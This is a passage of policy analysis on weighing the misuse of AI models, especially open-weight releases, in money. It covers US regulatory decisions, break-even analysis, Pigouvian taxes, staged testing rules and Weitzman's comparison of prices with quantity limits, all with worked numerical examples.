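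Ignoring the tail amounts to setting an unknown probability to zero, so it doesn't solve the problem either. Weitzman proposed judging each danger by how far existing knowledge limits the worst case. He worried less about genetically modified crops than about climate change, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations and few of them spread uncontrollably. He also worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. For climate change, there was no comparable record of so much greenhouse gas entering the air so fast.

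Rare catastrophes deserve much more weight when tests suggest that a model could help someone make a pathogen than when its main misuse is writing scam letters. Losses from fraud have a practical limit because a swindler can take no more than his victims own, and each new victim takes some effort. A pathogen can spread without further help from the person who released it, and so can some malicious software.

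## How do governments weigh misuse harms in money?

A government deciding whether to restrict a model has to compare deaths in a possible epidemic with the hours the model saves its honest users. Regulators usually make such comparisons by converting both sides to money. US agencies have done this for decades with car safety and air pollution. But when they considered open-weight models in 2024 and 2025, they weighed the risks and benefits in words rather than dollars.

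### How agencies analyze a rule

An analyst first estimates what will happen if the agency does nothing. This baseline has to include changes that are already on the way. If a foreign laboratory will probably publish an equivalent model in six months, the benefit of a rule that stops a domestic developer from publishing is only the harm it prevents before then. This is the same comparison as marginal risk, applied to a rule instead of a release.

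The analyst then compares several versions of the rule. In the running example, with substitutes taken into account, publishing the model brings honest users $20 million a year and adds $10 million of harm, so a ban on publishing would cost $10 million more than it saved. A rule that allowed only hosted access might keep $15 million of the benefit and prevent $8 million of the harm, for a net gain of $3 million over publishing. An agency that considered only the ban would wrongly conclude that it should do nothing.

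Costs and benefits arrive in different years, so analysts discount the later ones. At a yearly rate *r*, a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its size. The choice of rate matters a great deal for distant catastrophes. A $10 trillion loss 30 years from now counts as $5.5 trillion at 2%, $4.1 trillion at 3% and $1.3 trillion at 7%.

US agencies take their discount rates and methods from Circular A-4, a guide that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. OMB first revised it in November 2023 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), setting a standard rate of 2% to replace the original 3% and 7%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text, so the 2003 text is in force in late 2026. In April 2025 OMB also restored the earlier version of Circular A-94, a companion guide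 for government spending. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, supports updating the original Circular A-4, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

The same presidential order requires agencies to name ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. A new restriction on AI models may therefore need more than a favorable cost-benefit analysis.

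Agencies put a money value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the department's current figure, for analyses in 2025 prices. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and incomes rise. Other agencies set their own values.

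When the net benefit of publishing a model is small, one expected death a year can turn it into a loss. In the running example, publication has a net benefit of $10 million a year. If it also caused one expected death a year, the analyst would add $14.2 million to the harm, leaving a net loss of $4.2 million a year.

### What the US government decided about open weights

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report covers models that are useful for both civilian and harmful purposes. According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, the agency compared three options: restricting the weights, monitoring them while preparing to act,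 and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and recommended no restriction "at this time".

NTIA did not think the evidence justified restriction, but it left open the possibility of restricting later models. It wanted audits and disclosure from the developers of the most advanced models, and more research into what future models could do and how to make them safer. It proposed that officials track indicators of particular risks and set thresholds in advance for reconsidering the policy. NTIA listed limits on access among the possible responses, and admitted that its report offered little insight into future releases.

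NTIA's *Recommendations* allow for restriction if the risks "sufficiently outweigh the benefits", but don't give a number for "sufficiently". The agency avoided one because measuring the marginal risks and benefits would, in its view, be "extremely difficult" even if officials could perfectly predict what models would be able to do (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024).

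Gathering evidence before acting has option value for a government, as delaying release does for a developer. But while the government waits, developers can keep publishing weights that nobody can recall, so NTIA's approach preserves the government's choice only about future models.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on advanced chips and models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the requirement covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 calculations and exempted open-weight models. The bureau judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers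 publish weights without a license "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models", according to the rule as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post. The law firm Milbank also described the exemption as the government's present assessment in *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025).

The bureau also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The open model is a free and better substitute, so a spy gains little by stealing the closed models' weights. Under this exemption, the release of a more powerful open model would have removed controls from some closed ones.

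The Bureau of Industry and Security did not put a dollar value on either the risks or the benefits of AI. For the risks, it cited intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expertise make biological or chemical weapons. For the benefits, it listed possible gains in health care, education and food supply, which it described as coming from models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". That phrase fits vetted access much better than a public download, so it lends little support to the exemption for open weights. NTIA had not put a dollar value on misuse either.

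Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to rescind it and told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau promised a replacement. By July 2026, its federal record linked the rule to an entry whose title began with "Rescinding". The reversal removed the controls on closed weights and left open weights as unrestricted as before. The department's June 2026 export order, which Khawam (2026) discusses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, again concerned closed models.

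No US, UK or EU agency appears to have published a cost-benefit analysis that puts a money value on the misuse of open weights. Anterola and colleagues note that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The two thresholds are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths at $14.2 million each come to $710 million. But the laws use them to set which risks companies must address, not to compare those risks with a model's benefits.

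An agency could estimate the harm from misuse with Anterola and colleagues' method, which uses test scores as proxies for quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the chance that a novice's attack succeeds. Converting a score into a chance of success is a weak point, because trials of uplift have given imprecise results.

### Break-even analysis

Homeland-security regulators have a similar problem with terrorism. Nobody can reliably estimate how often terrorists will attack a particular airport or pipeline, and an intelligence agency with a good estimate might keep it secret. The US Transportation Security Administration regulates security at both, so it uses break-even analysis, which calculates how much risk a rule must remove for its benefits to equal its cost. Circular A-4 recommends this method when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit.

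The analyst describes an attack and estimates its cost in dollars. Suppose an attack would kill 300 people and destroy $500 million of property. At $14.2 million per life, the total loss is about $4.8 billion. A rule that costs $100 million a year then breaks even if it prevents one such attack every 48 years. The analyst repeats this for milder and worse attacks, and officials judge whether the rule is likely to prevent attacks that often.

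For a rule on AI models, let *C* be the yearly cost and *L* the loss from a catastrophe. The rule breaks even if it reduces the yearly probability of the catastrophe by

*C*/*L*.

With a cost of $2 billion a year and a loss of $10 trillion, the required reduction is 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. A rule that cut the probability from 0.10% a year to 0.08% would just pay for itself. Whether a rule could achieve that depends on how large the risk was to begin with:

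| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk that the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.04% | 50% |
| 0.02% | 100% |
| 0.01% | The rule cannot break even |

Substitutes limit how much risk any rule can remove. If three-quarters of the risk comes from attackers who would get a comparable model elsewhere, even a perfectly enforced rule removes only a quarter of it. The starting probability then has to be at least 0.08% a year for the rule's benefits to cover its costs.

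Two rules also cannot both remove the same risk. If the starting probability is 0.1%, at most five rules could each reduce it by 0.02 percentage points, but a dozen agencies could each publish a break-even analysis in which that reduction looked modest.

### Reference figures for large losses

Analysts usually base *L* on past disasters. For pandemics, a common source is an October 2020 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. They estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Just under half of that was lost output, and most of the rest was the value of lost lives and damaged health. They valued each of 625,000 expected deaths at $7 million. Using the Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million would have raised the total to about $19 trillion.

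Cyberattacks have cost far less. *Wired* reported in 2018 that the White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, at about $10 billion. In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit, estimated that an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. AI played no known part in either attack.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which prices scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, goes up to human extinction. One of its methods takes the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and the other values each life at $50,000. The two give a range of $487 trillion to $600 trillion, and the *Playbook* uses the midpoint. If the analyst instead valued eight billion lives at $14.2 million each, the loss would be about 200 times larger. (The US figure reflects American incomes, so it is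 too high for most of the world.)

The last column of this table applies the break-even formula to a rule that costs $2 billion a year:

| Loss | Estimate | How often the rule must prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Damage threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | $1 billion | Twice a year |
| Jaguar Land Rover attack, 2025 | $2.5 billion | Every 15 months |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Every 5 years |
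| COVID-19, United States only | $16 trillion | Every 8,000 years |
| Human extinction, midpoint in the *Playbook* | $543.5 trillion | Every 270,000 years |

Officials could use past attacks to judge whether a rule would prevent one attack like NotPetya every five years. No historical record could show whether it would prevent one catastrophe every 8,000 years, let alone every 270,000, so the problem of fat tails returns for the largest losses.

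### Objections to the numbers

One objection is that analysts have to invent the probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of advanced AI, describes catastrophic losses by when events occur and how much each costs. Analysts can draw on physical models for many natural disasters, but for AI they have trouble even describing the event, such as what a biological weapon made with AI's help would look like. They therefore cannot say how its possible losses are distributed. The paper also cites an argument that machine-learning researchers have no agreed standards for measuring catastrophic risk.

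Break-even analysis leaves officials to guess how much a rule would reduce the risk. If informed estimates for the $2 billion rule ranged from 0.002 to 0.2 percentage points, the rule would prevent between $200 million and $20 billion of expected harm a year, and the analysis could not show whether it was worth its cost. The method works better for cheap rules. A testing requirement that cost $50 million a year would need to reduce the risk by only 0.0005 percentage points to break even, so people who disagreed widely about the danger might still agree to adopt it.

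Critics also object that analysts leave out benefits of access. The $2 billion might cover only what companies spend on compliance. If honest users also lost $8 billion of benefits, the rule would have to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, five times as much as before. Commey counts privacy, competition and local control among the benefits of a release policy, and few of these have a market price. He also notes that controlled access can cause large one-time losses, for example if attackers break into a provider or many services fail together. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the benefits depend on whether a developer shares its training data and code as well as the weights, so a single estimate for "openness" would be misleading.

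An analyst can also credit open weights with benefits they do not produce. A public comment on the 2025 export rule, published by the Cato Institute, argued that US innovators need their models to spread around the world because this gives them usage data for research. Restricting hosted models would reduce that data, but releasing open weights provides hardly any of it, because the developer does not see what people do with their own copies.

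Some harms are also hard to price. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. A person who would pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death probably does not have $1.42 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance, so the figure is least reliable for the worst catastrophes. Economists disagree about ordinary hazards too. In 2023, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. The economist W. Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for the approach, as quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026). Sexual images made without a person's consent are even harder to price, because much of the harm is neither a risk of death nor a loss of money.

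Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that governments implicitly put a money value on harms even when they refuse to estimate one. Suppose a restriction would cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects it as too expensive has implicitly treated the catastrophe as costing less than $2 trillion. Standards stated in words also require a judgment about money. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce risks to "acceptable levels" whether or not they publish the weights. Whoever enforced that standard would have to decide how much a developer must spend to remove a little more risk.

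But outsiders cannot work out the implied price unless they know what probability officials assumed. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have thought that a catastrophe would cost far more than $2 trillion, but that licensing would barely reduce the risk because foreign developers would keep publishing. If it had stated how large a reduction in risk would have justified licensing, critics could have challenged that figure directly.

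## Can a tax make users or developers pay for misuse?

A government that has put a money value on misuse could charge people for the harm they do and leave everyone free to use the model. Economists call a tax equal to the harm an action does to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. He observed in *The Economics of Welfare* that business owners generally consider the private return on what they do, not the return to society. Where the two differ, self-interest leads owners to make choices that are worse for society, and a tax equal to the difference corrects this.

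In the ideal case, the government taxes each use according to the harm it does. A malicious user in the running example then owes $5 million and gives up unless he expects to make more than that, and nobody has to decide in advance who deserves access.

Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018), in *Tax design in the alcohol market*, derive the same rule for drinkers. Each person should pay a tax rate equal to the harm done by their last drink, but no government can set a separate rate for each person. Everyone pays the same tax on a bottle, even though frequent binge drinkers, who are 7% of the US population, drink 45% of the alcohol adults consume. AI misuse in the running example is far more concentrated, since ten people in a million do all the harm.

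### A uniform fee on access

When users' intent is hidden, the fee equals the average harm of $50 per user, and its effect depends on who leaves because of it. Suppose honest users' yearly gains are spread evenly from zero to $400, with an average of $200. A $50 fee then drives out the one in eight honest users who gain less than $50, or about 125,000 people. They lose $25 each on average, or $3.1 million in total. A swindler who expects to make several hundred thousand dollars pays the fee and keeps using the model.

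The fee itself prevents almost no misuse, but it raises about $44 million a year from the people who stay. The government could spend this money on compensating victims or catching criminals. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count redistribution and funding regulators among the proper aims of AI taxes.

Peter Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best fee when everyone has to pay the same one. He was writing about congested facilities, such as roads on which some drivers cause more delay than others. Let *h*ᵢ be the harm that person *i*'s use does to others, and *s*ᵢ the amount by which that person's use falls when the price rises by a dollar. The best fee is

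*t* = Σ*h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*s*ᵢ.

The best single fee per use is an average of the harms each person's use does to others, weighted by how strongly each person responds to price. Struyven (2012), a set of teaching notes titled *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, derives this by considering a small increase in the fee *t*. The use that people give up was worth just *t* more to them than it cost to provide, so each use that person *i* gives up costs society *t* and saves other people *h*ᵢ. The net gain per unit of increase is therefore Σ(*h*ᵢ − *t*)*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is how much person *i* cuts their use in response, and the government should keep raising the fee until that sum reaches zero.

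In the running example, about 2,500 honest users leave for each dollar added to the fee. The best fee then depends on how many malicious users leave, which depends on how much they expect to gain. In this table, their expected gains are spread evenly between zero and the figure in the first column.

| Largest gain a malicious user expects | Malicious users who leave per extra $1 | Best uniform fee | Yearly gain to society from the fee |
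|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.025 | $50 | $3.1 million |
| $10,000 | 0.001 | $2 | $5,000 |
| $1 million | 0.00001 | 2 cents | 50 cents |

Only in the first row, where criminals respond to price exactly as honest people do, is the plain average of $50 the right fee. If they expect to make up to $1 million, the best fee is two cents, and if they ignore the price altogether, it is zero. (Diamond's formula counts everybody's gains, including the criminals'. Leaving theirs out would raise the fee by less than half a cent.)

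Uniform taxes also do badly in less extreme cases. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) found that even the best gasoline taxes remove less than a third of the social loss from vehicle pollution, because both the pollution and the response to price vary from vehicle to vehicle. In the running example, with criminal gains of up to $1 million, the best fee removes about one part in 100 million of the loss.

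The best fee can even be negative. Suppose the honest users include the 1,000 programmers who each prevent $30,000 of damage, and they respond to price as other honest users do. Diamond's formula then gives a subsidy of about $30 per user, because a lower price attracts more programmers and hardly any more criminals. The subsidy would cost the government about $32 million a year for a net gain to society of $1.1 million, so it would be worthwhile only if raising the money did very little harm elsewhere.

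Diamond's formula assumes that one person's demand does not depend on how much others use the service. He found that when demand does depend on others' use, the fee should be lower if the most harmful users care little about price and a lot about congestion. For example, a toll that keeps cautious drivers at home also clears the road for reckless ones. Similarly, if honest users left a busy AI service, they would free computing power for everyone who remained, including criminals.

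### Charging by quantity or by product

A fee could instead depend on how much people use a model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses the "token tax" that Korinek and Lockwood proposed in 2025, which would apply to the AI output that companies sell. The tax is meant to raise revenue and discourage waste, but it would also affect some kinds of misuse. A spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message might stop if each message cost more, but someone who needs a few dozen answers about a pathogen would hardly notice the tax. It wouldn't stop a determined hacker either. AISI's long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.6, and twice that would still be cheap for anyone expecting to steal thousands.

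Governments can also tax some products more than others. Griffith and colleagues found that when prices rise, heavy drinkers are less willing than light drinkers to give up alcohol, but more willing to switch drinks. A high tax on strong spirits therefore falls mainly on heavy drinkers and moves them to weaker drinks. If the 18% of households that buy the most alcohol cause 95% of the harm, setting the best rate for each type of drink gains about £400 million compared with the best single rate.

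The equivalent for AI would be a surcharge on whatever malicious users want most, such as help in attacking software. It would work well if few honest people wanted the same thing and if criminals gave it up when the price rose. Neither condition looks likely to hold for hacking. Defenders want the same help, because they test their own systems by attacking them. Sorting users by intent would work better than a surcharge, if the provider could do it.

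### Taxing the release of weights

All of these charges have to be collected at the time of use, and the developer cannot do that once people run downloaded weights on their own machines. A government could tax the companies that host open-weight models, but that would miss criminals with their own hardware. It could also tax computing power in general, but that would again be a uniform fee. A tax meant to reflect the danger of a particular set of weights therefore has to be charged on their release.

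Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, propose a global tax on AI developers and consumers, based on evaluations of how much a model could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could lower its bill by adding safeguards or restricting access to its most dangerous models, and could earn offsets by helping to stop the spread of such weapons. Pan and Cheng concede that nobody fully understands these risks yet and that exact measurement may be impossible. They also argue that a moderate tax would not hold back innovation, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had already cut the cost of language models by as much as 96%.

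The right tax on release might be large. Suppose publishing the weights in the running example does $50 million of harm a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5%, that harm is worth $1 billion on the day of release. The benefit to honest users, $200 million a year, is worth $4 billion, so release would still leave society $3 billion better off. But a developer that gives its weights away collects none of that benefit. If taxed $1 billion, it would probably keep the model closed, and society would lose the $3 billion net gain.

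A Pigouvian tax works on a factory because the factory's customers pay for what they get, so the owner can weigh sales revenue against the tax. A developer that releases model weights for free has no revenue from them to weigh. For the developer to make the right decision, the government would have to pay it for the benefits of the release as well as charge it for the harm. A government that could estimate both might as well permit or forbid the release directly.

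A national tax is also vulnerable to leakage, a pitfall that Faivre and Cen examine. If one country taxes releases, developers elsewhere can publish untaxed weights that everyone can download. Pan and Cheng suggest that participating countries could reward responsible developers with tax credits and freer trade in chips, and put tariffs on countries that do too little. They borrow this from William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club, whose members would impose modest trade penalties on outsiders.

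### When developers and regulators disagree about the harm

Guerreiro and colleagues analyze taxes on a developer that sells its model. In their model, *N* identical households can each buy access, and the developer charges *p*, the most they will pay. Each user does some harm to every household, but the size of this harm is uncertain. The developer expects each user to cause harm *g*D per household, while society expects *g*S, which may be higher. The developer itself suffers a share *χ* of the harm to one household, where *χ* is either 0 or 1.

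Without a tax, the developer sells to everyone if

*p* ≥ *χg*D,

but a planner who counted everybody's losses would allow this only if

*p* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*g*S.

Suppose a million households would each pay $200 for the running example's model. Each of the ten malicious users will do either no harm or $60 million of harm, depending on which kind of model it is, and society thinks the two cases equally likely. The expected harm is then $300 per user, which exceeds the $200 each household would pay, so the planner would not allow a full release. The developer goes ahead because it bears at most 0.03 cents of that $300.

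A tax on realized harm makes the developer pay for whatever damage occurs. If the developer shares society's estimate of that damage, it expects to pay $300 for each $200 sale, so it makes the same decision the planner would. Unlike a fixed fee, this tax also gives the provider of a hosted model a reason to find and remove malicious users, because it then avoids paying for all the harm they would have caused.

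But suppose the developer thinks the model has only a one-in-four chance of being dangerous. It then expects to pay $150 per user and releases the model to everyone. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the government can collect $600 per user, but only after people have been harmed. Damages in court have the same weakness. The tax also does least to restrain the most optimistic developer, which is the one most likely to release its model.

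The regulator could instead set the tax in advance, equal to the harm the regulator expects. The developer's optimism then no longer lowers its tax bill, but it does affect how many people the developer uses to test the model. The developer can sell to a limited group in the first period before deciding whether to sell to everyone in the second. A larger group does more expected harm but is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is.

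Suppose that the two periods count equally and that the chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of households in the test. The planner would test on 250,000 households, with an expected loss of $100 each, or $25 million, and a 50% chance of learning whether the model is safe. That information is worth $100 million, because half the time it allows a release that gains $200 million. A 50% chance of getting it is therefore worth $50 million, and the test gains $25 million on balance. The optimistic developer expects good news three times out of four, so it values the information at $150 million and tests on 562,500 households.

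A tax could correct this too, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was. If the regulator asked, the developer would have a reason to feign pessimism, because that would lower its tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the best single rate per user, set without this knowledge, is a compromise between developers with different beliefs and generally falls short of the best outcome. (Weitzman's well-known comparison of prices with quantity limits turns on a different unknown, the firm's costs.)

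They therefore propose a rule in two stages. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release at once if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it allows only a test, limited to the number of users the planner would choose. In the second stage, it looks at the test results and either approves the model for everyone or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because a developer at least as optimistic as society always wants to test on at least as many users as the limit allows.

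| Policy | Early users, if the developer shares society's estimate | Early users, if the developer is optimistic | Value to society over both periods, if the developer is optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −$200 million |
| Tax on realized harm | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | $0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 250,000 | 562,500 | +$19 million |
| Limited test, then approval or withdrawal | 250,000 | 250,000 | +$25 million |

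With these numbers, the tax on expected harm falls moderately short, achieving three-quarters of what the two-stage rule does. Financial regulators already use something like the first stage. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach.

Guerreiro and colleagues use society's estimate as their benchmark, and the last column depends on that estimate being right. If the optimistic developer were right, releasing the model to everyone at once would be worth $200 million and the two-stage rule only $87.5 million. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a tax on realized harm performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides disagree little.

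### What changes when nobody can withdraw the model

The second stage of the rule assumes a release can be reversed, which is true of hosted models but not of downloaded weights. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has zero weight. The regulator then allows the release if *p* is at least (*N* + *χ*)*g*S and forbids it otherwise.

Their main objection to a tax on expected harm is also weak in this case. The optimistic developer made the wrong decision because it overvalued what it would learn for the second period, and that information is useless when the first decision is final. A tax equal to the harm the regulator expects would therefore lead to almost the same decisions as a permit. The only remaining error comes from the developer's own share of the harm, which is at most about a millionth of the total. So for released weights,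 the larger obstacles to a tax are that the harm must be estimated and that a developer that gives its weights away doesn't collect *p*.

Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a tax that would reproduce their two-stage rule by confiscating the revenue of any developer that sells to more or fewer people than the regulator wants. This tax is effectively a quota, since the regulator still has to choose the number of users. It would have no effect on a developer that earns no revenue from the model.

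### Why Gans reaches a more favorable result

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that a tax set in advance can achieve the best outcome. In his model, scientists choose which of two competing technologies to improve, and firms in different industries adopt whichever suits them better. Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people learn about the harm by using it. The regulator taxes the technology's seller an amount equal to the expected harm in each industry, given the evidence so far, and does not adjust the tax when the true harm emerges.

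Firms then adopt each technology exactly as widely as they should. The scientists, who can foresee the tax, also divide their efforts between the two technologies in the best way, although the regulator does not tax or direct research. (This second result needs a particular formula for how effort turns into discoveries. Without it, too many scientists would crowd into the leading technology even if neither did any harm.)

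Gans's result differs from that of Guerreiro and colleagues because he assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of how likely harm is, so his regulator never has to correct for a developer's private optimism. In his main case, firms and scientists also already make the best choices in the first period, so the tax does not have to influence how much anyone experiments. It applies only in the second period, when a tax on expected harm works almost perfectly in Guerreiro and colleagues' model too.

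Gans's tax also requires a separate rate for each industry, based on how much harm the technology does there. A regulator can tell a bank from a hospital, but it can't set different rates for fraudsters and honest users if both sign up with the same form, so his result does not solve the problem of hidden intent.

Gans doubts that governments could apply the ideal tax, because taxing a technology that has not yet done any harm may be politically difficult. If they tax only proven harm, some users will switch to the rival technology, whose dangers nobody has established. Gans finds that the tax on the proven danger should then be lower than the harm it does, and in some cases zero. A tax on an AI model known to help hackers could similarly push people toward a newer, untested model.

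Even with this limitation, he finds that a tax does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and that making people pay after harm occurs does at least as well as a tax. These rankings apply when the benefits of a sufficiently improved technology could outweigh the harm. When the harm exceeds even those benefits, he concludes that the case for prohibition is stronger.

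## When is a limit on access better than a price?

A regulator that wants people to use a model less can charge a fee and see how much they use, or it can limit use directly. With full information, it could get the same result either way, because it could order whatever level of use a fee would produce. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which works better when the regulator has to guess what a restriction will cost. He noted that Western economists tend to prefer prices, but found little in theory to justify a general preference. Large companies almost never run their own divisions by setting internal prices, and Ford and General Motors gave it up after trying it on a small scale.

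### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman wrote about the supply of something desirable, such as clean air. For an AI model, let *q* be the amount of use that a rule holds back. Its benefit *B*(*q*) is the harm it prevents, and its cost *C*(*q*) is the value that users lose. Developers and their customers know this cost, but the regulator can only estimate it. The advantage of a price over a limit is then approximately

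*σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

Here *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about what another hour of use is worth. *C*″ measures how steeply that value falls as people use the model more. *B*″ is negative, and its size measures how steeply the harm from another hour rises. A price is therefore better if the value of another hour changes faster than the harm, and a limit is better if the harm changes faster. A larger *σ*² makes the choice matter more but does not change which is better.

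Suppose a regulator thinks the right level of use for a hosted model is 10 million hours a year. At that level, the regulator expects another hour to be worth $30 after running costs and to do $30 of harm to other people. The value of another hour falls by $4 with each additional million hours, so *C*″ is 4. The regulator's estimate of this value is off by $8, with equal chances of being too low or too high, so *σ*² is 64.

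First, suppose every hour of use does $30 of harm, however much people use the model, so *B*″ is zero. The formula then gives a $30 fee an advantage over a limit of 64 × 4 / 32, or $8 million a year. If an hour turns out to be worth $8 more than expected, people paying the fee use 2 million more hours, all worth at least the harm they do, which a limit would have prevented. If an hour is worth $8 less, they use 2 million fewer, whereas a limit would have let them keep using hours that do more harm than good.

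If the harm from another hour instead rises by $12 with each additional million hours, *B*″ is −12. The formula then gives 64 × (−12 + 4) / 32, or −$16 million, so the limit is better. When demand is higher than expected, people who pay the $30 fee still use 2 million more hours, but the last of those hours does $54 of harm.

The regulator's uncertainty about harm does not appear in the formula because it affects the fee and the limit equally. This no longer holds if harm and value rise together, as they often will with AI. A model that is better than expected at finding software flaws is worth more to defenders, but it also lets attackers do more damage. With Weitzman's correction for this, the fee's $8 million advantage in the example with constant harm becomes an $8 million advantage for the limit if the harm per hour is also $8 higher whenever the value is $8 higher, and $8 lower whenever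 the value is $8 lower.

### How steep is the harm from AI?

The answer depends on whether the regulator limits the number of users, how much they use the model, or what the model can do.

If ten in every million users are malicious, each additional million users adds about as much harm as the last. Likewise, in routine fraud, the thousandth scam letter probably does about as much harm as the first. By Weitzman's formula, a price is better than a limit in both cases, but a uniform fee still fails because swindlers hardly respond to it.

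Harm may rise more steeply with automated searches for software flaws. The searches do little damage while maintainers can fix flaws as fast as people find them, but once maintainers fall behind, every new flaw remains open to attack.

Harm is likely to rise most steeply with capability. A model that can explain nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen may add little danger, but one that can explain all ten may add a great deal. Weitzman's example of such a threshold was the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. A limit may also be easier to check than a price. He pointed out that pollution seeping from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a regulator can more easily check whether a model passes a test than price the harm from each answer.

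This argument for capability thresholds, which some companies and governments already use, works only if the regulator knows roughly where the danger begins. Suppose a model will cause a $10 billion loss if its test score exceeds some level, and the regulator knows only that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100. Each additional point in that range then adds the same $200 million of expected harm, so a limit has no advantage over a price unless better tests narrow the range.

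The case for limiting access also depends on whether attackers can find a substitute. Weitzman observed that if a country can import a good at a fixed price, a shortage of domestic production costs only that price. Similarly, withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equivalent one. In Commey's model, with the other inputs at their baseline values, controlled access is the best policy only when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find a substitute. Open weights with safeguards are best at moderate levels of misuse, and the range of levels where this holds widens as attackers find substitutes faster.

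### Where the comparison breaks down

Weitzman's formula assumes that a regulator can adjust the quantity by small amounts. But a developer either publishes a set of weights or doesn't, so a tax set slightly too low leads to full release and one set slightly too high leads to none. Weitzman warned in a footnote that without the usual assumptions about the shape of costs and benefits, there may be no price at which a producer would choose the desired output.

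Limits on use also stop working once a developer publishes a model for download. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, anyone with a copy can compress it so that it runs more cheaply, or build it into an autonomous agent, without the developer's knowledge.

The formula also treats everyone's use as equally harmful. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) drops this assumption. Its regulator knows the average harm per unit of use but not whether heavy or light users cause it. The regulator can set any schedule of prices and limits, and chooses the one with the best worst-case result. In the worst case, the heaviest users do all the harm, so the best policy is to cap each person's use and charge no tax below the cap. A uniform tax equal to the average harm is best only if the regulator knows that people who want more of the good tend to do less harm per unit.

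To set the ceiling, the regulator compares the cost of lowering it slightly with the average harm. Suppose a tenth of users are at the ceiling and each would value another hour at $80, which averages $8 across all users. If an hour does $5 of harm on average, the ceiling is too low.

When people either have access or don't, Kang's rule allows only a ban or no intervention. In the running example, access is worth $200 to the average user and does $50 of harm, so the regulator would not intervene. In the worst case, a fee would drive away only honest users. A limit on each person's requests could still slow down a spammer, at least until he opened more accounts.

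A single leak can also defeat a limit on who holds the weights, because anyone can then copy the leaked file. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of losing a copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 5% with 50 holders and 63% with 1,000.

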